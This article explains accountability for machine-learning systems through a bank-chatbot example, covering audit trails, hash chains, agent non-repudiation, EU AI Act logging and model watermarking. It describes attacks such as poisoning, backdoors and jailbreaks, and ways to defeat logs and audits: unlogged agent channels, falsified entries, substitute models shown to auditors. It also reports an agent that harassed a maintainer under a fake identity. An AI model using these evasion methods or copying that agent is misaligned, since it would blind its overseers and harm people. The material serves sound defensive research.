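# Accountability mechanisms for machine learning systems and how they relate to security research

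## What accountability means for a machine learning system, and where security research enters

Accountability is a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Machine learning systems are programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and the people and companies that build, sell and run them are the ones who answer for them. Logs, audits, incident reports, usage monitoring and lawsuits are all accountability mechanisms, because each helps establish what a system did, who was responsible, or what should follow. Security research is relevant to all of these mechanisms. Security researchers attack systems to learn how they fail against an opponent, so that the systems can be better defended.

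### Actor and forum

The definition comes from political science. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defined accountability narrowly so that he could establish whether the European Union suffered from accountability deficits. Under his definition, an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. The forum can be a court, a regulator, an oversight committee or a journalist. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) read the definition as four questions: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances.

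In a hypothetical case, a bank puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to generate more text. The bank licenses the model from the company that trained it. The chatbot looks up the bank's product documents before replying. A customer asks whether she can close a five-year savings bond early, and the chatbot replies that she can, free of charge. She closes it and loses £4,000 in penalties.

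The bank is the obvious answer to "who", though the company that trained the model might also be accountable. "For what" is harder to answer. It could be the one false sentence, or the decision to let a chatbot quote penalties with nobody checking. The accountable party owes an answer to the customer, and perhaps also to a financial regulator acting for all the customers who got the same reply and never complained. Somebody also has to settle the circumstances, including whether a complaint obliges the bank to hand over the transcript or only to apologise. Cooper and colleagues add that the accountable party need not be the one at fault, because institutions sometimes choose an actor that has the money to pay or can give an explanation.

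*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the test to AI itself as the actor. A forum should be able to request information from the AI, discuss that information with it and sanction it, and Kun finds that in too many cases people can do none of this. Cooper and colleagues consider the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" a mistake because it shifts the duty from developers, owners and operators to an object that cannot bear it. Their argument is stronger in the case of the bank's customer. She can question the chatbot and get replies, but fining the software would neither repay her nor give anyone a reason to fix it.

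### Answerability, traceability, attribution, audit, assurance

Answerability is the part of accountability that requires explaining and justifying what was done. If the bank must write to the customer to say how its chatbot works and why the launch seemed safe, it is answerable, but it is not accountable unless someone can then order a refund or a fine. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of language-model applications and found that accountability was often treated as interchangeable with transparency, explainability or liability. They call transparency on its own "publication without consequence". They also found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring whether they work.

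Explaining an outcome requires traceability, the ability to link the outcome to the model version, data, settings, decisions and people that produced it. For the savings bond, the bank would have to recover the conversation, the model version that ran that afternoon, the standing instructions the bank had given it, and the product document it looked up. But developers update a model and its safety layers after release, and their business customers alter the document collections, so, as Chaturvedi and colleagues point out, the system a regulator inspects may not be the one that runs the following week.

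Attribution means working out which party caused a failure or act of misuse, and a complete record is not enough to do this. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a film recommender. Nine retrieval routes each nominate up to 200 films for a user, a fusion step merges the lists and keeps 200, and a ranking model displays the top ten. For one user, *Mary Poppins* missed the top ten, and the researchers suspected a route that had never nominated it. Switching off that route alone changed nothing. Switching off three other routes still left the film out, but then switching off the suspected route as well brought it in at sixth place, because that route had been supporting the film's competitors.

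Across 258,809 such cases, switching off one component at a time found at most 7.45% of the component-and-case pairs that the fuller search identified as responsible. The exact figure depends on the definition of a cause that Li and colleagues adopted. Their method tries every permitted combination of settings, which is feasible with nine or ten components, but they do not claim it would scale to a commercial system. Still, an engineer at the bank who removes one suspect document, sees the same wrong answer and clears the document's author may have missed a cause by testing that document alone. Li and colleagues also distinguish causal responsibility from blame. Finding the decisive component does not establish what anyone intended or who should pay.

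An audit is a formal examination of a system or organisation against stated claims or standards. For example, the bank's regulator might test the claim that the chatbot never misstates a fee. Assurance is confidence, based on evidence, that a system meets its requirements. The bank has some assurance if it asked the chatbot several thousand questions about fees before launch and kept the results. Trust can exist without such evidence, as when managers are confident in the chatbot merely because they liked a demonstration.

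### The parties, and why nobody steps forward

Several parties may have contributed to the £4,000. The *developer* trained the language model. The bank is a *provider*, since it offers customers a service built on somebody else's model. *Data suppliers* gathered the training text and wrote the product documents. The *user* typed the question, and an *adversary* may have interfered at any stage. An *auditor* or *regulator* examines the result. One organisation can have more than one of these roles, and real deployments often involve other parties, such as a software firm that the bank hires to connect the model to its documents.

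In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to holding people accountable for what computers do. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited these barriers in the context of machine learning.

Nissenbaum called one barrier to accountability *many hands*. Different teams frame the task, collect the data, choose the type of model, train it, pick the best version and monitor it in use, and any of them can introduce a harm. A company that builds on a pre-trained model also inherits the work of the many people who made that model. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing a harm to its source difficult but possible.

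The barrier of *"bugs"* is the excuse that errors are a fact of life in software. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, since everyone expects a statistical model to be wrong some of the time. Chaturvedi and colleagues cite a proof that a model calibrated to its training data must produce false statements at a rate no lower than the share of facts that appear there only once. So the bank can truthfully say that some wrong answers were inevitable, but letting the chatbot quote penalties unsupervised was the bank's own decision.

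People can also treat the *computer as scapegoat*, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Cooper and colleagues describe a hypothetical skin-cancer detector with 94% accuracy. Each tumour it misses falls within the promised error, so its makers can present the error rate as inevitable, even though people decided that 94% was good enough. They also note that a company can switch between excuses. If the public won't accept the error rate as a reason for one patient's harm, the company can call that case a bug, and if the public rejects that explanation, the company can reply that the model performed to specification.

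*Ownership without liability* is the most deliberate of the four. Firms assert strong property rights in their systems while disclaiming responsibility in the terms of service, and some refuse independent auditors, citing trade secrecy. In a newer variant, firms shift the blame to the user. Cooper and colleagues cite Tesla and accidents involving its Autopilot driving feature. The bank would do the same by telling customers in small print to verify everything the chatbot says.

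These barriers can change. Cooper and colleagues observe that the field traced much of the discrimination in models' predictions to skewed training data and came to expect developers to correct for it. Researchers could instead have treated discriminatory predictions as "bugs" or blamed them on the nature of statistics.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, are less hopeful about AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision. They drew on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to identify 20 conditions under which, they argue, no amount of effort can achieve accountability. They detected 17 of these in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. One OpenClaw agent had targeted the maintainer of a software project that rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and the person running it could not be identified, so the software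 was the only visible actor.

That is a real gap, but Nguyen and colleagues say "regardless of effort" holds only while the arrangement of actors, systems and institutions stays as it is. A rule that every agent must have a registered operator would change that arrangement. They also chose OpenClaw partly because of the incident, so 17 out of 20 does not show how common the condition is. The older barriers describe a bank's case well enough, since a bank has a name and an address.

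### When the failure is somebody's work

The wrong answer about the bond may have been an accident. It may also have been an attack, or the groundwork for one. The basic types are these:

- **Evasion.** The attacker alters an input so that a trained model misjudges it, often with changes too slight for a person to notice. A forger might adjust the image of a cheque until the bank's fraud detector passes it.
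- **Poisoning.** The attacker corrupts the data from which the model learns. In one form, a backdoor, the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger that the attacker chose.
- **Model extraction.** By sending many queries and studying the outputs, the attacker builds a working copy of the model, to save the cost of training one or to rehearse other attacks in private.
- **Privacy attacks.** These recover information about the training data. A membership inference attack establishes whether a particular person's record was in it, and other attacks reconstruct the records.
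- **Jailbreaks.** A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent, for instance a role-play that gets the bank's chatbot to explain how to open an account under a false name.

Jailbreaks differ from the rest because the model does a competent job for the user, as in the last example. This is *misuse*, the use of a working model for a harmful or forbidden purpose, and the user is among the parties who may be held accountable. In a poisoning case, a stranger who slipped a false fee table into the bank's documents is to blame for it, but the bank still has to explain why its chatbot relied on unvetted text.

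All five are attacks on models. Security researchers also use models to test other things, as when a tester asks a language model to look for holes in the bank's payment software. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) begins by distinguishing the security of machine learning from the use of machine learning to solve security problems. The distinction matters in practice because the two kinds of researcher face different rules. Someone who probes the chatbot for jailbreaks has to consider the provider's terms of service. Someone who uses a model to test the payment software needs the bank's permission, as any tester of that software would, and also needs a model that will carry out the task, although its safeguards may not reliably distinguish a tester from a thief. Even if a provider exempts jailbreak research from its terms, the second researcher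 still needs both.

### Recording what one cannot prevent

Computer security used the concept of accountability long before machine learning became a commercial product. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder defined a "principal", the entity to which a system grants permissions, as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". They set out eight design principles for protecting information, then added two from analysts of physical security that they thought applied only imperfectly to computers. One of these was *compromise recording*, the idea that a mechanism that reliably records a breach can sometimes replace a more elaborate one that prevents it. Their example is a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get at the papers only by damaging the cabinet, so the owner will find out and, if the papers were a battle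 plan, can draw up another.

They had doubts because a computer break-in usually leaves no physical signs of forced entry, and a clever attacker can undo the damage and edit the record of it. Smith (2012) revisited the list and found that event logging and auditing had nonetheless become an essential feature of every secure system. The objection still holds, which is why engineers build logs in which later changes can be detected.

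Papernot applied the principle to machine learning in a 2018 keynote. The argument for it is that the alternatives are weak. Proving before release that a model meets its security policy would be the best protection, but outside privacy nobody knew how to state such a policy precisely. Testing is usually judged by how many lines of a program it executes, which is nearly useless for a neural network because almost any input runs every line.

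Where proof is unavailable, a gatekeeper could inspect each query and reject the hostile ones. However, services often check only weakly who is sending queries, and an attacker can manipulate the model's confidence to mislead a gatekeeper that relies on it. The remaining option is to keep records and analyse them afterwards. This will not stop an attack, but it makes it harder for the attacker to go unnoticed. Papernot gives the example of a service that logs queries that exactly or nearly match its training records, and treats a burst of them as a sign of membership inference.

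Papernot acknowledged that nobody knew how to tell an attacker's reconnaissance from ordinary use. Three years later, Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021) reported little progress in *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy research on machine learning. They knew of no mechanism for detecting a privacy attack in progress, and an attacker could defeat a leading method for detecting extraction by using ordinary public data for the queries. The filing cabinet is therefore an imperfect model for the bank's chatbot, because a log may contain every word of an attack without the bank being able to tell that one took place.

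### The 2021 governance scheme

The same survey combines these pieces into a scheme that Chandrasekaran and colleagues call machine learning governance. It starts with *ownership*, because nobody can hold a company to account for a model that the company can plausibly disown. Owners can support their claims with records from the training run or with watermarks, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model so that it can be recognised later. Once ownership is clear, *accountability* comes from attributing known failures to a party and auditing for undiscovered ones. *Assurance* is the evidence that the owner gathers in advance, during data collection, training and deployment. The last part, *life-cycle management*, means patching a released model, making it forget data it should not have learned from, or retiring it. Under this scheme, the bank would identify whose model gave the advice,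 find what went wrong, produce its pre-launch evidence, and then correct or withdraw the chatbot.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues use "accountability" more narrowly than Bovens does, to mean establishing which party is responsible. They introduce the forum and its sanctions separately, through a game. In their example, a regulator sets limits on privacy loss and on unequal treatment of groups. A company then commissions two builders, who compete without seeing each other's choices, and accepts one of their models. The regulator checks that model, issues fines or rewards, and can revise the rules before the next round.

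The privacy limit in the example uses differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about how much any single record can affect the result of training. For a training procedure *M*, any two datasets *d* and *d′* that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes *S*, it requires that

$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d') \in S]$$

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The regulator in the example requires an ε below 10. Since *e* to the tenth power is about 22,000, a model could pass inspection even if one customer's record made some outcome nearly 22,000 times as likely. The threshold is only an illustration, and a mechanism may leak far less than its limit allows. Still, a customer who does not know what the limit permits may learn little from being told that a model is compliant, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues admit that ordinary users will struggle to interpret such parameters.

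Papernot's keynote and the 2021 survey date from before general-purpose chat models reached the wider public, and their typical system is a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories. The adversary in them steals a model, corrupts it, feeds it deceptive inputs or spies on its data. The survey's list of attacks omits jailbreaks, and the scheme does not really cover a user who gets harmful help from a model that is working properly. The scheme also assumes an honest regulator, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge.

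The survey shows two ways security research bears on accountability. First, it supplies evidence. The bank may sincerely believe that its chatbot refuses to help with fraud, but a tester who gets it to help gives the regulator something to ask about. Second, it attacks the tools of accountability. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite work in which extraction defeated watermarks, so that the thief's copy no longer carried the owner's mark, and other work in which model owners could evade an accurate fairness audit by showing auditors a simpler, more presentable model in place of the real one.

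Rules against misuse, in turn, constrain security research. A researcher testing whether the chatbot will help launder money has to type much the same prompts as a launderer would. The provider may well close the researcher's account as well as the launderer's, unless it has offered a safe harbor, which is a commitment not to penalize good-faith researchers who follow set rules.

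## Audit trails: recording what a model or agent did

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events and decisions, designed so that later changes to it can be detected. For the £4,000 savings bond, it would let the bank and its regulator trace what happened, including who had agreed that a chatbot could quote penalties at all. An ordinary log file is easy to edit unnoticed, so engineers protect audit trails with cryptography.

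### What goes into the record

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sets out what to record, from the first training data to the handling of complaints. It recommends keeping approvals, waivers and formal statements, each with a named owner, a reason and a scope, in the same record as the technical events. Agents need more detailed entries because one agent can take thousands of actions in a session. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes eight fields for every action, which make up the last row of this table. The other rows follow Ojewale and colleagues.

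| Stage | What to record |
|---|---|
| Data | Sources, collection method, licences, filtering steps, the resulting dataset version, and who approved its use |
| Training | Base model, code version, settings, dataset version, and an identifier for each saved model |
| Evaluation | What the tests covered, their results, and the limitations known at sign-off |
| Approval | Who authorised release, for what use and on what conditions, and any waiver of a normal control |
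| Deployment | Which version went live, when and where, with what standing instructions, document sources and safety filters, and who can change it |
| Operation | Usage data, filter activity, complaints, incidents and fixes |
| Each agent action | The proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, the command that ran, its effect, the material the agent had read, the software versions, and who delegated the task |

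Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of the audit trail. The reasoning varies between models and raises privacy problems, and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. An investigator would lose a possible clue to why the agent acted, but would still have a record of what it tried to do.

A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's performance and limits, covers only part of what an audit trail should record, and only as it stood at release. Experiment trackers such as MLflow and Weights & Biases capture settings, datasets, code versions and scores in detail, but usually not who approved a change or why. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, raise an objection that matters more in a dispute: the person who runs the experiment also controls the tracker, and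 can edit the logs or share only the runs with good results.

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need for audit trails with a hypothetical bank whose AI assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators want to know which version was live, which settings were active and whether anyone had pushed through an emergency fix, but the answers are scattered across trackers, configuration files and email threads. With an audit trail, they could search one record by deployment and date. They would still have to interview staff about why this customer got bad advice, because a trail shows the order of events, but not whether one caused another. Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small software library to show that such recording is feasible. They leave to future research whether auditors would make good use of the records.

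### A chain of four entries

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. Changing one comma in the data produces an unrelated digest, and for a sound function nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. In a hash chain, each digest covers both the new entry and the digest before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the entry, $H$ is the hash function, the double bar means joining the two pieces end to end, and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value.

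Suppose the bank's log has four entries and, after the complaint, a manager rewrites the third. The digests below are invented and have only four characters, whereas those produced by the widely used function SHA-256 have 64.

| Entry | Stored digest | Digest recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk committee approves model version 7 for savings questions | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Version 7 goes live | a94b | a94b |
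| 3. Manager *waives* human review of penalty quotes (now reads: *orders*) | 30d2 | 81b6 |
| 4. Chatbot tells customer that early closure is free | e5f8 | 4d07 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 81b6 for the third entry but finds 30d2 in the log, which shows where the record stops matching. If the manager replaces 30d2 with 81b6, the mismatch moves to the fourth entry, whose stored digest depends on the old third one. Once the manager replaces that digest too, every digest is correct, even though the log records something that did not happen. A computer can make these changes quickly, even in a long log. A hash chain therefore protects the bank's customer only if someone outside the manager's control has a copy of the original digest, e5f8.

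### Signatures, Merkle trees and anchors

One way to protect the last digest is to sign it. Making a digital signature requires a secret key, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The manager can't sign 4d07 without the secret key, but the bank can if it holds the key. Keita and Homan therefore require an independent service to hold it. The service receives only the digest, not the log.

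Some systems use a tag that takes less computation, which the sender and the checker compute with the same secret key. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, uses these tags to reach decisions within microseconds. But a tag proves nothing to an outside adjudicator who distrusts the operator, since the operator could have produced it.

Even a proper signature proves only that someone used a particular key. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from proving that a person understood and intended what followed, which remains an open problem. If a bank employee signs off the task "tidy up the fee documents" and an agent deletes one of them, the signature covers the task, but people could disagree about whether it covers the deletion, and more cryptography won't resolve that disagreement.

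A chain also makes it awkward to prove a single entry, because the auditor has to replay everything that came after it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The recorder hashes every entry, then hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single digest, the root, remains. To prove that the savings-bond entry is in the tree, the bank supplies the entry and the neighbouring digest at each level. The auditor hashes the entry, combines the result with each neighbouring digest in turn, and compares the final digest with the root. Each level halves the number of digests, and $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million, so about 20 digests prove membership among a million entries. With SHA-256 they take up 640 bytes, and the bank does not have to reveal any other entry.

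Anchoring means placing a root or a final digest where the log's owner cannot change it, such as a public blockchain, a public append-only log or a timestamping service. If the bank had anchored e5f8 on the day of the conversation, the manager's new chain, ending in 4d07, would not match it. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), an anchor shows that a record existed in a particular form by a particular time. It does not show who wrote the record, whether they had the authority to do so, or whether the content is true.

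Bindschaedler and colleagues measured what each layer contributes by tampering with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed every reordering and nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed changes to the last event because no later event has a hash that would reveal them. Merkle trees over batches of 100 events caught these changes too. Neither layer exposed a fork, in which an operator keeps two internally consistent histories and shows them to different parties. With anchoring, the verifier caught all ten forks. Because the mathematics is meant to expose these attacks, the perfect scores confirm that the software works but are weaker evidence of how a real attacker would fare.

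An anchor protects only the events recorded before it, so anchoring more often is safer but costs more. Anchoring after every 100 events on a cheap network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events, given measured transaction sizes and assumed prices. On Ethereum itself, it would cost $6,885. At one event per second, either option leaves up to 100 seconds of history unprotected. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a blockchain is useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral record-keeper. They consider write-once storage enough for an internal audit, and two firms that already trust the same timestamping service can use that service instead.

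### Agent non-repudiation

In computer security, non-repudiation means that a party cannot credibly deny something it did. Keita and Homan extended the idea to AI agents in 2026. Their definition starts from a list of designated actions, such as tool calls, file writes and messages. For each designated action that an agent carries out, the record must contain an entry that fixes three things:

- **Identity:** which agent performed the action.
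- **Content:** the inputs and outputs observed at the time.
- **Position:** where the action came in the order of the session.

No one, including the agent and its operator, must be able to deny or alter an entry in the audit trail without a verifier rejecting the record and locating the altered entry. When one agent starts others, the entries also name the parent agent, so an investigator can reconstruct which agent started which.

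Keita and Homan also require that each designated action be logged before it takes effect, which they call completeness "by construction". Telling an agent to log its own actions does not meet this requirement, because a faulty agent could act without making an entry. Their tool, K-Veritas, places a recording hook at the point where the agent calls its tools. *OmniEye* (2026), a system for analysing police body-camera footage developed with the police department in Rochester, New York, is an early application of agent non-repudiation. Its log records who or what produced each machine finding, human correction and agent claim.

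Other recent designs guarantee less about a log's completeness and more about its other properties. Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) guarantees the integrity of the events it receives, but explicitly does not guarantee that it receives all of them. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) concentrates on what an entry means. A log entry that reads "payment blocked" might mean that the system decided to block the payment, that someone sent the stop instruction, that the payment software carried it out, or that someone later checked that the money had not moved. AIREP has a separate type of record for each, called *decision*, *control*, *execution* and *effect*, so a bank cannot present a record of the decision as evidence that the money did not move.

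Abak also grades the evidence. The lowest grade means that a record is well formed and its digest is correct, but a forger can meet that standard with an entirely invented chain. The middle grade requires a signature from a key that the verifier has accepted, and the highest also requires an independent witness to the latest digest in the chain. None of the grades proves that the reported event took place.

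In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) try to calculate responsibility from the record. Agents sign every message they send each other and cite the messages that prompted it. After an accident, the software reruns the incident with selected messages changed or removed, much as Li and colleagues switched off components of a film recommender. An agent is culpable only if its messages contributed to the outcome and broke a duty registered in advance.

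The concern with false blame goes back to PeerReview, a system that Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel published in 2007. Each computer in a network keeps a tamper-evident log that the others can inspect, and a computer that has behaved correctly can always rebut a false accusation. Du and Chen address a harder case, in which the accusation is true but misleading. A malicious agent can follow the rule "if the victim's message is present, issue the harmful command and cite it", which makes an innocent message a real cause of the harm. In 600 simulated incidents, these attacks always made the victim a full cause, but Audita never found the victim culpable.

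| Design | Measured overhead | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | About 48 microseconds (median) and 512 bytes per event | At least one of these holds: the blockchain anchors survive, the verifier's keys are safe, or a copy of the log exists elsewhere |
| AIREP | None: Abak tested correctness, not speed or storage | The verifier knows which keys to trust, and any witness is honest |
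| Audita | For attribution, computing time doubles with each added candidate cause and reaches about a second at eight | Investigators can rerun the incident exactly, agents influence each other only through recorded messages, and nobody steals a key |

Forty-eight microseconds is negligible compared with the time almost anything an agent does over a network takes. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder was preparing an anchor, but a live system could do that work in the background. The delay is therefore a weak reason not to keep such a log. Audita's first assumption is harder to satisfy, because a company that reaches somebody else's model over the internet usually cannot rerun a conversation exactly. Du and Chen accept that the proof then weakens to a statistical estimate. They have tested Audita only on simulated incidents, though they based the accident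 structures on 42 public records of robot accidents.

### How an adversary gets around the record

The easiest way to defeat a tamper-evident log is to keep an event out of it. An agent's action may bypass the recording gateway, or two agents may coordinate through an unlogged channel. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination in their simulations off the recorded channel, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible. Audita did not shift that responsibility to anyone innocent, but the guilty party benefited because it went unassigned.

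K-Veritas is meant to prevent this for every action that passes its hook. However, Keita and Homan concede that when K-Veritas records experiments, someone who controls the operating system can feed it false readings. The agent version is also software, so the completeness of its record depends on the machine it runs on, which usually belongs to the operator. One remedy is hardware that attests to an outsider that an unmodified recorder is running. Keita and Homan leave this to future work, as do Bindschaedler and colleagues.

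An entry can also be false when it is written. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) warns that an attacker who controls the software running an agent can produce false records that pass every signature check. Bindschaedler and colleagues follow Schneier and Kelsey (1999) in holding that cryptography can protect what a machine recorded before a break-in, but that nothing it records afterwards can be trusted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues more modestly that a signature commits the signer to an account of an action, even though it doesn't prove that the action happened. This makes it harder for a bank that signs a false entry to blame a clerical error later.

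Some designs keep the signing key away from the agent. In Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the surrounding software makes each tool call and signs a receipt for it, so a language model cannot forge a receipt for a search it never ran. *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for communication between agents, keeps the key in the kernel, a protected layer beneath the agent. It treats a valid signature as proof that the named agent performed the action, which holds as long as the kernel is sound. Both designs restrain a dishonest agent but would not stop a dishonest operator, who controls the layer that signs.

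An outside anchor exposes a wholesale rewrite of the log, like the manager's, if the witness is honest. Abak points out that a corrupt witness could sign two conflicting histories, and that exposing this would take several witnesses who compare their records. An operator can also delay anchoring until it has altered the log, so someone has to watch for late anchors.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, observes that commercial monitoring products collect their records from inside the agent's software or from its operator's systems. This common arrangement is the weakest, because if an attacker takes over the agent, the code that misbehaves also writes the record. In Figuera's alternative, a protocol called Sello, the service that receives each call signs a receipt for it, encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public append-only log. If a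 bank's agent sends an instruction to a payments company, the company's receipt records what arrived, even if the agent's own log differs. Each receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds of computing and 467 bytes.

An agent that calls no participating service leaves no receipts, and a service could collude with the operator. Whoever runs the public log could return only ten of twenty genuine receipts, and the owner couldn't tell that any were missing. In the savings bond example, the only outside service might be the model provider, which has an interest in who takes the blame. Still, Sello comes closer than the other designs to providing independent evidence of the action itself. The larger obstacle is that services have no particular reason to issue receipts, and Figuera put adoption in 2026 at zero.

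### Full logs and private customers

The record that would settle the savings-bond case also contains details of a customer's finances. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging metadata rather than text where possible, redacting any text that is logged, and keeping fuller logs separately under stricter access rules. They also recommend logging who reads the logs, and they warn against using them to monitor workers or users. But metadata would show only that a conversation took place with version 7 on a given afternoon. Proving that the chatbot promised free closure requires the text of the conversation, and a provider looking for misuse may need that text too.

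A common compromise is to put a digest of the transcript in the audit trail and store the transcript elsewhere. The digest does not always hide the original text because, as Abak warns, anyone can hash likely guesses and look for a match. British bank account numbers have eight digits, and an ordinary laptop could hash all 100 million possibilities in minutes. Mixing a secret value into each digest prevents this, but a bank must then protect the secret and still have it when an auditor asks for proof years later.

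Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event with its own key, so that a bank can show an auditor three events without revealing the rest. Each event key derives from a key for the whole batch, so if a court orders the bank to hand over the batch key, every event in the batch becomes readable.

Deletion is harder still, because European data protection law (the GDPR) gives people a right, in some circumstances, to have their data erased, while an append-only log is designed to keep everything. The usual answer is to keep the digest and destroy the key, which leaves the text unreadable. In Agent Flight Recorder, destroying one event's key does not make its text unreadable, because the bank can derive the key again from the batch key. The bank has to destroy or replace the batch key, and separately preserve any other customers' records that it wants to keep. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not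 claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR. Doing so also removes evidence, since the remaining digest shows only that some record once existed.

### The logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires logging for "high-risk" systems, including those used in credit assessment, employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime so that others can trace and monitor how they work. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. A borrower who learns after a year that a system scored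 her wrongly may find that the log has been lawfully deleted, unless banking rules required the lender to keep it longer. A chatbot that answers questions about savings bonds would probably not count as high-risk, even at a bank in the EU.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed fields, according to the National Law Review, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade body. Du and Chen describe the Act's logging obligation as already in force, but although the Act itself is in force, that obligation does not yet apply.

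The postponement gives providers time to build better logs than the Act requires. As Bindschaedler and colleagues note, Article 12 does not prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering. A provider could meet the article's recording requirement with a file that its own engineers can edit.

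## Tracing models and outputs to their source

An audit trail helps only people who have access to it. Without one, investigators may have to identify the owner of a stolen model on another company's website using only the model's replies, or identify which language model wrote a fraudulent letter to a bank's customers using only the letter. These tasks require different tools, but every tool compares what an investigator can observe with something a developer planted or recorded beforehand.

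Chandrasekaran and colleagues want ownership claims to be unforgeable and undeniable. Most of the research addresses owners who want to reclaim a stolen model. But after an accident, the owner may prefer to disown the model, and a developer that holds the only key to a watermark can refuse to run the test for it. The evidence is more useful to a regulator if the developer had to deposit it with a third party before release.

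### Whose model is this?

A developer watermarks a model by training it to have a hidden behaviour. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), Adi, Baum and colleagues trained an image classifier to give randomly chosen labels to a set of abstract pictures. The owner commits to the pictures and labels before any dispute, for example by depositing a digest of them. If the owner later suspects theft, it reveals the set, and a verifier shows the pictures to the suspect model and counts the matching labels. With 100 pictures and ten possible labels, an unrelated model should match about ten by chance and would almost never match thirty. A language model can similarly be trained to answer a nonsense question with a nonsense answer chosen in advance.

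This kind of watermark is a backdoor that the owner puts into its own model, so methods that remove backdoors can remove it too. A thief can train the model further until the behaviour fades. Extraction can also remove the watermark unintentionally, because the copy learns only from the thief's queries, which are unlikely to include the secret pictures.

Fingerprinting identifies a model without changing it. The owner finds questions that its model already answers in a distinctive way and commits to the questions and answers, and a verifier then asks the suspect model the same questions. Language models vary their wording, so it is hard to decide which answers count as the same. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) criticises an earlier method, TRAP, for identifying an exact model but missing versions that have been trained further or compressed.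 The 2026 method restricts the suspect to a fixed set of answers. Unrelated models that have learned the same public facts will then agree on many questions, so the method also limits how far a modified copy may drift from the expected answer and how close an unrelated model may come to giving it.

Whoever hosts a stolen model controls its inputs and outputs, and so can refuse suspicious questions or alter the replies. As *iSeal* (2025) points out, the verifier usually has only black-box access, meaning it can only send inputs and see outputs. Researchers had mostly tested fingerprints against harmless changes, such as further training or merging with another model. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) designed attacks for a hostile host. The attacks completely bypassed ten recent schemes while leaving the models useful to customers.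 *iSeal*, published two months later, adds encryption and error correction, with a guarantee that holds only within a stated theoretical bound.

Dataset inference, which Maini, Yaghini and Papernot introduced in 2021, checks a suspect model for traces of the owner's training data. The owner commits to its private training records and supplies similar records that it didn't use in training. For each record, the verifier measures how much the input must change before the suspect model's prediction changes. Records a model was trained on usually require larger changes, and a stolen copy inherits this tendency. A statistical test then compares the average change required for the two groups. In experiments on image classifiers, 50 training records were enough to conclude with more than 99% confidence that someone had stolen the model.

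That confidence depends on innocent models showing no such difference. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that, with black-box access, the test could wrongly flag a model trained on entirely different records of the same general kind. Two banks that train fraud detectors on similar card payments could therefore implicate each other. A thief could also evade the test by retraining the copy to even out the difference, though this would make the copy somewhat less accurate. In 2024, Maini, Jia and colleagues adapted the method to language models by combining many weak signals across a whole dataset. They reported no false positives, but their test needs held-back text of exactly the same kind as the training text, which a newspaper or novelist may not have.

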